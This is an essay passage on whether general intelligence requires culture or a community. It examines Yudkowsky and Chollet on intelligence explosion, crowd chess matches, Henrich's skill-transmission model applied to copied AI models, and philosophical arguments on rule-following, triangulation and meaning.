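If thinking is 1000 times faster ($s = 1000$), a 50-fold gain requires the share of time spent waiting for results, $w$, to be about 2 per cent. If researchers spent half their time waiting, the gain would be just under twofold. Yudkowsky expects fast thinkers to redesign their experiments so that they wait less. This is plausible for experiments run on computers, but less so for those involving patients or crops. Neither he nor Chollet gives a measurement of $w$.

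They also disagree about whether civilisation's progress is linear. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has not sped up recently, which he blames on bureaucracy. However, he thinks a graph of world GDP is enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. He seems right, but world GDP is the output of a civilisation, so its growth is no evidence that a lone mind could grow exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a middle position. He agrees that more minds working faster would speed up discovery, but expects progress to accelerate mainly because people keep using their tools to build better ones.

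### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky cites a chess game to show that the intelligence of many brains does not simply add up. Between June and October 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. The "World Team" chose each move by vote, with advice from four young coaches. Kasparov won after 62 moves, although the team had what Yudkowsky calls thousands of times as much brain matter. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the inefficiency of human speech as a way of connecting brains.

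The contest was less lopsided than that sounds. About 50,000 people took part at some point, but Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that only about 5,000 usually voted, and that 90 to 95 per cent of those voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 people did most of the regular unofficial analysis. Kasparov had help from other strong players and a chess program, though the World Team also used computers.

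Kasparov could also read his opponents' plans, because they debated their moves on a public bulletin board. He confirmed after the game that he had followed the discussion to his advantage. The World Team could not see his analysis. The game is therefore a badly flawed test of one brain against many.

Some accounts blame the defeat on cheating. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery* attributes Kasparov's decisive advantage to the 51st move, which the team chose after someone had compromised the voting system. Microsoft, which hosted the game, denied that anyone had rigged that vote, although one team member later showed that he could supply 5 per cent of a vote by himself. But later computer analysis found that the position was still a draw after move 51. The team made its fatal mistake on move 54, when it played the move that its most influential coach and many people on the bulletin board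 had recommended. Another coach had suggested a move that would have held the draw. An e-mail delay then spoiled the vote on move 58, but the game was already lost. The group therefore did overrule a member who was right, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of groups. Kasparov didn't see the position clearly either, since his own analysis straight after the game missed the winning line.

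In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen draws the opposite lesson from the same game. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of voters in an earlier match. The crowd that played Kasparov did far better, and Nielsen credits its organisation, above all the work of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so that people did not waste time on lines others had refuted. The team played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50.

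A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is $d$ points weaker can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a gap of 350 points this is about 0.12, yet after 50 moves the team had a position that it could have drawn. The same commenter suspects that a few experts with a day to think would have done as well without the crowd, because slow play with books and computers narrows the gap between players. One game cannot settle which of them is right.

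Later games have had mixed results. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 people, who had five coaches and posted over 30,000 comments on a forum. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on the fifth move. The draw is hard to interpret because by 2025 anyone at home could use chess programs far stronger than Carlsen, whether or not the rules allowed it.

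These games suggest that organisation matters more than the number of brains. Kasparov's win bears on the collective claim, that general intelligence must consist of many agents. It doesn't show that a mind can do without inherited culture, because he had trained with coaches since childhood and knew openings that generations of players had worked out.

### From board games to science

Yudkowsky's better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play and passed human players within days without studying any of their games. He sees no sharp difference between this and learning to reason or do science, and says that civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play". Chess and Go programs refute the claim that no single agent can get much further than civilisation on any problem. Yudkowsky challenges anyone who makes this claim about only some problems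 to say which ones, and why.

There is reason to doubt that self-play would work as well in science as it does in Go. In Go, the rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world, and the final score is always clear. A scientist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait. Nobody can supply a simulator that is already right about what the scientist is trying to discover, and people often disagree beforehand about which question is worth asking. People built up civilisation's knowledge through thousands of years of encounters with the world.

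This means that success at Go was weak evidence that a machine can do science alone, but it doesn't show that a machine cannot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. Likewise, a system that makes silly mistakes may still be very capable at other tasks.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has since come partly true. He asked whether a superhuman AI would be unable to solve protein folding, and in 2020 the program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. No human could have done that by thought. But AlphaFold had learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, so it too built on a culture's work.

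### Did every earlier leap come from society?

More recently, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues from history that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new social unit that could think in ways its members could not, rather than from an upgrade to individual brains. In this account, primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast the people in them. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, and they read recent work on "societies of thought", dialogue-like reasoning inside single models, as a sign of the same pattern.

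The primate example is weak support for the view that general intelligence must be social. The evidence that intelligence grew with group size is largely that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Even if social life caused this growth, it did so by enlarging individual brains. The cause is also in doubt. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which MIRI, in its reply, takes as a sign that bigger brains were bringing increasing returns.

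The pattern holds for writing and bureaucracy, but there was no alternative, because human brains have hardly changed in the past 5,000 years. Any large improvement in that time had to come from somewhere else. Similarly, for most of history the only way to haul a heavier load was to add people or animals, or to arrange them better. Thousands of years of consistent evidence could have led an observer to conclude, wrongly, that engines would never do the job.

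The cases aren't independent either, because they all happened in one line of descent and each needed the one before it. Evans and colleagues forecast what will happen if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, though they also call the single-mind picture "almost certainly wrong". The history they describe makes it reasonable to expect that social organisation will matter for AI, as it has for everything else people have built. But it can't rule out a single system reaching general intelligence, because until recently nobody could try improving the system itself.

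### Intelligence and techne

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they use the word "intelligence" for two different things. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human techne has grown enormously over historical time, though human intelligence has changed little. Franklin's sailors in the Arctic were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik who lived there, but had far less of the techne they needed.

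Chollet is talking about techne when he writes that our problem-solving ability lies mostly outside the brain, and it's hard to disagree. Yudkowsky's reply, that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, is also about techne, though he explains the gap by intelligence. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) in effect sides with Chollet when he says that whether intelligence can explode amounts to whether the economy can. He notes that economic growth has sped up sharply before, but that recent trends give some reason to doubt it will again.

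Jebari and Lundborg also expect machines to overtake human techne gradually, because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and they therefore think human organisations could keep control of the machines. Such wide variation means that machines would pass some people before others, but the time between also depends on how fast the machines improve. Machines that improved fast enough would cross even a wide range quickly.

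A machine with great intelligence and no techne would be in much the same position as Chollet's gifted child of 10,000 years ago, but nobody has to build one like that. Yudkowsky asks why a superhuman AI could not simply "eat the Internet", and a machine that did so would acquire much of human techne without a human childhood. It would have inherited a culture's products, as the inheritance claim requires, and it might still go far beyond what any person has done with them. Whether it would have to rely on a culture at all depends on why people do. The psychologist Tom Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limits on our time, computing power and communication. If those limits are also why we need culture, premise 3 holds only for machines that share them.

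## Which human limits make culture necessary, and do machines share them?

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that three limits together explain why people build up knowledge over generations. Each person has little time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. These limits come with being an animal, so a machine might escape some of them.

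### Short lives and single brains

Hardly anyone lives for a million hours (114 years), and people must learn many things much sooner. Griffiths points out that people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long. Lifespan also determines how long it is worthwhile to keep trying new things. Suppose that testing a new method takes an hour, and the method has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving an hour every time it is used. The test is worthwhile only for someone who expects to use the method more than 100 times, so a person about to retire should stick with the old one. But if 10,000 machines could copy the result, the test would be worthwhile even if each used the method only once.

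Machines can also get far more experience than a person can. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that someone talking continuously at 150 words a minute would need more than 5000 years to say that many words.

Rubik's cube illustrates the human limit on computation. Computers have shown that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. This method fits in a short booklet, so it is easier to learn and pass on.

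Short lives and small brains would matter less if people could pool their experience directly. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that can transfer what it has learned to another copy of itself. People can't do this because they are encapsulated agents, whose experience reaches others only through a narrow channel such as speech. They compensate by specialising, writing things down and founding institutions that outlive them. Teaching gives a learner with little time the best examples, and language is the closest people come to copying information from brain to brain. Griffiths concludes that AI systems will need teaching and language only if they have to be encapsulated agents too.

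A population that learns in this way can do a calculation that none of its members does. Griffiths compares it to the particle filter, an algorithm for updating beliefs as evidence comes in. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 think a coin is fair and 50 think it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The coin lands heads, so the second group now looks more successful. Suppose each group attracts pupils in proportion to the probability it gave to heads, 0.5 or 0.8. In the next generation, about 38 people think the coin is fair and 62 think it is biased. Without anyone in the crowd comparing the two opinions, the population has reached the same odds as a single reasoner who began with no preference between them and applied probability theory. But one reasoner who could keep both opinions in memory could have done the calculation alone, and programmers routinely run particle filters on a single computer.

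The video-game experiment by Tessler and colleagues fits this account, since culture there mostly made up for the players' short lives.

These limits can't fully explain human culture, though. Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share them, yet hardly any besides humans build up knowledge over generations. The limits may explain why culture is useful, but not why humans have so much of it. Language also does more than carry information, since people seem to need it to count exactly. This matters less for machines, because a computer can store a large number exactly without a word for it.

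### How narrow is speech?

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that languages convey about 39 bits of information a second on average. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The study covered 17 languages whose syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits each, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. Speakers of languages with more informative syllables tend to talk more slowly, so the information rates are nearly the same.

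According to preliminary specifications from the chip maker NVIDIA, its NVLink connection moves a total of 3.6 trillion bytes a second in and out of each AI chip in the Vera Rubin system. That is 14.4 trillion bits a second in each direction, or about 370 billion times the rate of speech. A person talking nonstop for a million hours would convey about 18 billion bytes, which the link could carry in a hundredth of a second.

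The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because the figure for speech measures how unpredictable the syllables are, whereas the figure for the chips counts every digit, including redundant ones. A short sentence can also tell a listener a great deal if they know the background. For example, "The bridge is out" takes about a second to say and may change a driver's plans for the whole day. But even if the figure for the chips were a million times too high, the chips would still exchange information hundreds of thousands of times faster than two people in conversation.

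NVLink connects only the 72 chips within a rack. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a page by NVIDIA's business partner WWT, puts each chip's ordinary network connection at 1.6 trillion bits a second, a ninth of NVLink's speed.

### What copying a model passes on

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. A network connection running at 1.6 terabits a second could carry them in about five seconds if nothing else slowed the transfer, while reading them aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 6500 years. The copy starts with everything that training put into the original, including its errors as well as skills that nobody knows how to put into words.

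Copies can also learn together. Large models are usually trained by running many copies on different data at the same time. After each step, the computer averages the adjustments from all the copies and applies the average to every copy. Each copy therefore learns from all the data while processing only a small part of it. Medical students can't combine their learning this way, with each attending a different lecture and all of them learning what was taught in every one.

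Copying the weights leaves out a lot, however. An LLM also relies on its context, the text it can take into account at one time. What it learns during a task is in the context rather than the weights, so the copy has it only if someone copies the context too. Someone must also copy the files, tools and passwords that the original was using. Weights made for one network design seldom work in another. And if two copies have trained separately, one on law and one on chemistry, engineers generally can't add their weights together to get a model that is good at both. They can train one model on the other's answers, but that is closer to teaching than to copying.

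Copying doesn't weaken the inheritance claim, since the first model still had to learn from something.

### How many people does it take to keep a skill?

People can communicate only a limited amount to one another, so skills lose something each time they are passed on. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this loss mathematically, and Henrich bases his account of Tasmania on that model.

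In each generation, $N$ learners try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, whose skill is $z_h$. Most end up less skilled than the person they copy, but a few surpass that person through luck or experiment. Henrich describes the resulting skills with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak is at $z_h - a$, so $a$ is the most common loss of skill, and $b$ measures how widely the learners' skills vary.

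If a Gumbel curve has its peak at $m$, its mean is $m + 0.577b$, a little above the peak because of the long tail. The chance that any one learner's skill is below $x$ is

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-m)/b}\right).$$

The best of $N$ learners is below $x$ only if all $N$ of them are, and the chance of that is

$$F(x)^N = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-m-b\ln N)/b}\right).$$

This is the same curve shifted upward by $b\ln N$. On average, then, the best learner is better than the mean of the generation by $b\ln N$. The next generation copies that person and ends up with a mean of $z_h - a + 0.577b$. The mean skill therefore changes in one generation by

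$$\Delta\bar{z} = b\ln N - a + 0.577b = -a + b(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The loss in copying pulls skill down, and the chance of finding an exceptional person to copy pulls it up. Skill grows only if

$$N > e^{a/b - 0.577}.$$

A population needs about 616 learners to keep the skill if the common loss is seven times the spread ($a/b = 7$), about 1670 if the ratio is 8, and about 4550 if it is 9. Henrich estimated that around 800 Tasmanians could have been learning any one craft when Europeans arrived, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. According to the model, they could have kept a skill with a ratio of 7 but would slowly have lost one with a ratio of 8. These ratios are only examples. Henrich had no measurements of $a$ or $b$ for real tools and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply some.

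The model may also explain why rediscovering a skill might not save it. A gifted person on a small island may work out how to build a good boat, but nobody else's copy is likely to be as good, and the next generation has to learn from the best of those copies.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much the model's result depends on the lopsided curve. With a normal distribution, the general result held, but the same loss required a bigger fall in population. Vaesen also warned that the model probably overstates what a growing population gains, because everyone in it copies the best person. Henrich considered children who copy their parents part of the time, and found that this slows change without moving the threshold. But if everybody copies a parent, his equation predicts no change, so it assumes that copying a parent causes no loss on average, which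 seems optimistic.

### What if the copies are perfect?

Henrich was writing about how people learn from one another, so applying the equation to machines that copy each other is an extrapolation he did not make.

If $a = 0$, the threshold falls to $e^{-0.577}$, or 0.56, so one learner is enough to keep a skill alive. The skill still improves much faster in a community. A lone learner gains $0.577b$ per generation, while a thousand learners gain about $7.5b$, which is 13 times as much.

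With $a = 0$, a lone learner improves just by copying, because the most common result is an exact match and the long tail makes the average result slightly better than the original. If the average copy is exactly as good as the original, $a$ equals $0.577b$ and the change per generation is $b\ln N$, so a lone learner stays level and any larger group improves.

Copying a file of weights produces identical copies. With no spread in skill, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, so the skill neither declines nor improves, however many copies there are. In Henrich's model all progress comes from the differences that copying introduces, so perfectly copied systems need another source of variation. Developers might train copies on different data, or have them try deliberate changes and keep the ones that work. Every copy can then receive any improvement in full.

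The assumption that everyone copies the best is also more realistic for machines than for people, if there is a clear way to rank the machines. A computer can play a thousand versions of a chess program against each other overnight. It is much harder to rank a thousand versions of a program that writes history books, and copying the wrong one would spread its faults to all the rest.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to simulate people who learn from each other with help from AI. In one version, people who adopt AI let it do most of the work, which halves both error ($a$) and variety ($b$). In the other, they use it only for suggestions, which cuts $a$ by 20 per cent and $b$ by 5 per cent. The populations that hand over the work are more skilled at first, but those that use AI only for suggestions overtake them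 after 18 generations.

Henrich's formula suggests why. Halving both numbers leaves their ratio unchanged, so a skill needs as many learners as before, but each generation's gain is half as large. The milder cuts lower a ratio of 7 to about 5.9, which reduces the number of learners needed from 616 to about 204. Zhong and colleagues chose the percentages to illustrate the trade-off, so the 18 generations are not a forecast.

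### When skills die with their owners

In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) argues that human social life is largely a way of coping with death, since people's knowledge dies with them and newcomers arrive ignorant. To test this, Liu simulated a population of simple learning programs and varied only what happens to a skill when the program that has it dies.

The programs search for a hidden string of 0s and 1s. Each is scored on how many of its digits match, and it improves by making small changes. Programs die and are replaced at the same rate in every condition. In the copying condition, a successor receives the dead program's skill intact. In the loss condition, the successor starts without that skill but can read a shared record, limited in size, of what earlier programs found. In the control condition, every successor starts from scratch.

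Skill built up over the generations with copying and with loss, but levelled off in the control. Liu then gave a new group of untrained programs only the shared record.

| | Copying | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of individual programs | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Score of untrained newcomers with only the record | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Guessing scores 0.50, because a random digit is right half the time. Liu calls the copying population individually able but culturally empty.

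The design builds in most of that contrast. Liu assumed that programs in the copying condition don't need the record, so they store nothing in it, and newcomers who get a blank record are bound to score at chance. Liu acknowledges this and calls the difference structural. The test also prevents the copiers from passing on skills in their own way, which is like keeping human newcomers away from books and teachers and then concluding that humans have no culture. The score of 0.93 in the loss condition is more informative, because it shows that a record of limited size can carry nearly all of a skill to newcomers. However, the skill tested was a string of digits, which is easier to write down than a skill like riding a bicycle.

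Liu's best argument against relying on copies is that a copied skill "cannot survive a change of substrate". Engineers who switch to a new network design usually can't reuse the old weights. But as long as the old model still runs, they can pass on its skills by having it produce examples for the new one to learn from.

In a later version, storing things in the record became a heritable trait that put the individual at a disadvantage and could spread only through selection. If loss were enough to produce culture, the mortal programs should have evolved to store more than the copiers. Averaged over the tasks, there was no significant difference. A weak advantage appeared only when the task was too hard to relearn in one lifetime, and then only at one level of difficulty and not at a neighbouring one. Newcomers could usually relearn the task, so the record gave them little lasting benefit,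 and storing things in it seldom made up for the disadvantage. Liu now claims only that loss makes culture necessary for keeping skills, not that it makes culture arise. Most animals also lose everything they know at death, and this has not led them to keep records.

Liu also compared the simulation with real family trees. With copying, the correlation between a parent's status and its offspring's was about 1.0, compared with about 0.39 for European nobles and 0.05 for mathematicians and their doctoral students. The copying result is not very surprising, because a perfect copy has its parent's skill by construction. Liu treats the comparison as consistent with the theory rather than as proof of it.

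Humans cannot undo their actions, and another of Liu's experiments suggests that machines without this limit might find it harder to trust one another. In a trust game between learning programs, the rate of investment was about 0.95 when moves were final. It fell to about 0.05 when a program could undo its move, since a promise is little use if the other side can take it back. It is less clear how far this applies outside the game, because an operator can restore an AI agent to an earlier state but cannot thereby bring back an e-mail it has sent or money it has paid.

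### Limits that machines keep

Machines only partly escape the human limits. Their computing power is finite. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre could hold about 40,000 Rubin chips. It would draw as much power as about five million human brains, and all the copies of an AI system running there would have to share its chips. At 72 chips to a rack, the site would need more than 550 racks, so most pairs of chips could communicate only over the slower network between racks. Engineers therefore have to divide a large computation so that the parts that exchange the most data are close together. A machine with a hard enough problem may also need intermediate goals, as a person solving a Rubik's cube does, because it can't search every path to the end.

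Slow experiments delay copies of a machine just as they delay fast thinkers. A thousand copies could plant a thousand varieties of wheat in the same spring, but if each trial depends on the result of the one before, ten harvests still take about ten years.

Distance causes unavoidable delays. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, and a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a machine on Mars has to make quick decisions alone. Griffiths gives space exploration as an example of a job in which a machine would face many of the same limits as a person. A probe has little power and a slow, low-bandwidth connection to Earth. At two million bits a second, a rate within the range of present Mars orbiters, sending home a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 46 days. It would make more sense to send a summary,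 and the probe might need something like a language to do it.

Griffiths thinks that most machines will not face all three human limits at once. People are self-contained, act in real time and do a wide range of tasks, but engineers can usually design a machine that avoids at least one of these requirements. An AGI has to be general by definition, but it need not be self-contained. For example, a household robot could run most of its computation in a data centre, with a short delay.

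Most LLM agents now in use have weights that stay fixed while they work. Whatever an agent finds out on the job goes into its context, which has a maximum length, and is lost at the end of the session unless something saves it. Copies of the same model are therefore partly encapsulated, because they share everything they learned in training but not what each has come across since.

Copying the context helps only up to a point. Suppose a thousand agents have each worked through 100,000 tokens of material, or 100 million in total. An agent whose context holds a million tokens can take in only a hundredth of that. The agents therefore have to select what matters and leave it for each other in a shorter form, usually in words, for much the same reason that people need notes and instructions.

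But fixed weights are a design choice rather than a physical limit. Developers can train the next version on what their agents have learned, and they could do this more often than they do now. They may decide against it because retraining is expensive or because the material belongs to customers who want it kept private. So not every possible general intelligence would need culture for the reasons humans do, although those reasons partly apply to many of the agents in use today.

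## Can a mind have thoughts without belonging to a community?

Some philosophers argue that minds need a community because nothing about a being on its own could make its thoughts be about one thing rather than another, or make its answers right or wrong. If they are right, this need doesn't come from human limits, and even a machine with unlimited memory and perfect copies could not think alone. These are the main philosophical arguments for the participation claim, that any AGI must itself take part in the life of a community.

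### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what it is to follow a rule. In 1982 Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into a puzzle, without saying whether he accepted the argument. Scholars still disagree about whether the argument was Wittgenstein's, so they usually credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

Suppose that Ann has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

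$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If Ann wants to go on using the word as she always has, she should therefore have answered 5. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but something must make it false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic lets Ann consult, with perfect memory, every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. If she still can't find a fact that settles what she meant, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

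Her past answers don't show which rule she was following, because they fit both. She might say she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic then asks what makes her word "count" mean count rather than "quount", a similar activity that gives different answers for large heaps. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further instruction she offers.

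Perhaps Ann means plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The sceptic has three objections:

- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits her dispositions equally well.
- People are sometimes disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means, she has correctly worked out some other function.
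- A disposition determines what Ann *will* say, whereas a rule determines what she *should* say.

Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for the fact and asks instead when people are entitled to say that Ann means plus. They may say so if her answers usually agree with theirs and her mistakes are of a familiar kind. This practice helps a customer who wants five apples find a grocer who will hand over five, but it requires other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* considers a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. Any answer that seems right to him counts as right, so he can't make a mistake, and it makes no sense to say that he gets anything right.

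### Is a community any better off?

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, replies that a community has the same problem. If $B$ is larger than any number that anyone will ever add, then a function that matches addition for numbers below $B$ and gives 5 otherwise fits everything humanity has done or ever will do with "plus". So if the existence of such functions shows that Ann means nothing definite by "plus", it also shows that the whole community means nothing definite by it.

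Blackburn points out that agreement doesn't set the standard in arithmetic as it does in an orchestra, where a player is wrong simply because a note clashes with everyone else's chord. If everybody else began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, Ann would still be right to say 125. If people instead just treat one another as following rules, with no further fact behind it, then Ann can treat her past self the same way, since the members of a community are related to one another much as the successive moments of one person's life are.

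Kripke's Wittgenstein seems to have no good way out of this dilemma, but that doesn't show what fixes the meaning of "plus". Blackburn thinks that dispositions can determine more than Kripke allows. A glass would be fragile even on a distant planet that it could never reach, and in the same way, the right answer to a huge sum is the one Ann would accept if she repeated her usual steps often enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on the planet without changing its nature, whereas Ann would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that she has the potential to do so now.

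A Crusoe who has been alone from birth is a better test of whether following a rule requires a community. In an example Blackburn borrows from Michael Dummett, this Crusoe finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can do it whenever he likes, though perhaps only with the help of some diagrams. Surely he is following a method. Kripke allowed that we can say so, but thought that when we do, we take Crusoe into our community and apply our standards to him. Blackburn answers that we apply our own standards to everything we describe, including a tree on the island, and the tree would be there whatever anybody thought.

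Philosophers are still divided over whether a lifelong Crusoe could follow rules. *A Lifelong Crusoe and Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (2011) quotes a guide to Wittgenstein that says most commentators doubt a Crusoe could. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker disagree. They think a practice requires someone to do a thing regularly on many occasions, but does not require many people to do it.

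Wittgenstein's better-known argument against "private language" doesn't rule out thought in a solitary machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that his target was a language nobody else could possibly understand, because its words name sensations that only the speaker can know. A personal code isn't private in this sense, since other people could in principle decipher it. If a machine invented its own notation, engineers could at least try to work out what it meant from the machine's memory and behaviour.

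### Triangulation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by another route. In 1982 he wrote, as Glüer (2009) quotes him, that "rationality is a social trait. Only communicators have it." He called his argument triangulation. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, sets it out in thirteen steps, which come down to roughly these:

1. What a simple thought such as "there's a cow" is about depends partly on what usually causes it.
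2. If a creature has always been alone, nothing settles which cause counts. It could be the cow, the light from the cow or the pattern on the creature's retina. Even if it is the cow, the creature might be responding to a cow, an animal or something brown.
3. A second creature that responds to the same thing helps with the distance of the cause. Their lines of response cross at the cow, much as two bearings cross at a ship's position.
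4. This doesn't settle whether they are responding to a cow or to something brown. For that, a creature must itself treat some things as alike, and be able to get this wrong.
5. It must therefore understand the difference between how things are and how they seem.
6. Two speakers can understand this difference, because they can disagree about what is in front of them and settle the matter without either simply having the last word. A creature that disagrees with itself always has the last word.
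7. So only a creature that has talked with another about the world they share can have thoughts.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig asks in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* whether adding a second individual could give rise to thought if one alone had none. If the causes of one creature's responses are ambiguous, the causes of two creatures' responses may be just as ambiguous. Verheggen replies that this takes the point of view of an outside observer, whereas she is asking how the creature itself could come to understand that it might be mistaken. She admits that her answer is hard to accept because nobody can give the account purely from outside.

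Step 6 looks like the weakest. Suppose Crusoe eats a berry because he thinks it is the kind he ate yesterday, and it makes him ill. He did not decide that outcome. Blackburn points out more generally that anyone who sorts things to make predictions soon learns that what seems right may be wrong. Crusoe alone decides whether to blame the berry or yesterday's fish, but two people can also agree on the wrong explanation, and later events will then reveal the mistake to both of them or to neither. Disagreement is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't seem to be the only way.

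Davidson's conclusion also applies to animals. Couto notes that it has led many to regard him as a follower of Descartes, for whom creatures without language were mindless machines. Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees were much better than toddlers at using a stick to reach a reward. Davidson could accept this result and say that the chimpanzees did it without thoughts of the kind that a whole sentence expresses. That would protect his argument, but it would also mean that a creature can solve some problems without such thoughts.

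### Swampman

Davidson went further in a 1987 thought experiment, described in Philopedia's *Swampman Argument*. Lightning destroys Davidson as he walks through a swamp, and by coincidence another bolt rearranges nearby matter into a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica walks home, greets his friends and writes philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts and that its words mean nothing. It can't recognise his friends because it has never met them, and it never learned a word in the presence of the thing the word stands for.

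This verdict is in tension with Davidson's long-held view that a speaker means whatever a well-placed interpreter could work out from the speaker's words and behaviour. An interpreter would find Swampman exactly as easy to understand as Davidson. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) credits Ernest Lepore and Ludwig with noticing the tension, but argues that it goes deeper than they saw, because the example sets two incompatible accounts of meaning against each other.

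Verheggen can avoid part of the problem, since she thinks Davidson always required that someone had actually interpreted a speaker, not just that someone could. But then Swampman would presumably begin to have thoughts only after a few conversations, even though it could already do everything Davidson could.

Unlike Swampman, whose resemblance to the original person is a coincidence, a copied AI model resembles its original because copying preserved the weights that training produced. If the original had the right kind of history, one can argue that the copy shares it.

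### Commitments and concepts

The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that using a concept means taking on commitments. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it isn't claiming anything. A person who says that a curtain is red is committed to its being coloured, and can't consistently add that it is green all over. Other people may ask what entitles them to say so, and "I saw it in daylight" would be a good answer. For Brandom, the meaning of a claim is roughly what it commits the speaker to and what would entitle them to make it.

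Other people matter because they keep track of these commitments, much as players keep score in a game. Suppose Ben says that a bottle contains pure alcohol. Carla knows that alcohol burns, so she takes him to be committed to the claim that the liquid is flammable, even if he has never thought about it. The commitments Ben thinks he has made can therefore differ from those others attribute to him. Brandom uses this difference to explain how someone can be wrong about what follows from their own words.

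The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Brandom, who hopes to explain meaning without assuming it and so must begin with noises that people permit or penalise. A pattern of permitted noises seems to fit more than one interpretation, just as Ann's answers fit both plus and quus. It also isn't obvious that norms must come from a society. Hannah Ginsborg, too, explains meaning by how people ought to use words, but she traces this to a basic sense that one's own response is appropriate. She thinks this sense is natural and doesn't come from other people. Her account faces much the same difficulty as Brandom's.

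The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani applies these ideas directly to AGI. His book *Intelligence and Spirit* builds on Hegel's notion of *Geist*, or "spirit", which he reads as a conception of mind involving many agents. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) names Hegel, Brandom and Wilfrid Sellars as the main influences on Negarestani's book. In outline, Negarestani argues that a general intelligence must be able to question its own concepts and aims, which it can do only by giving and assessing reasons. He concludes that general intelligence is social in form, because reasons need a language and a language exists only where speakers interact.

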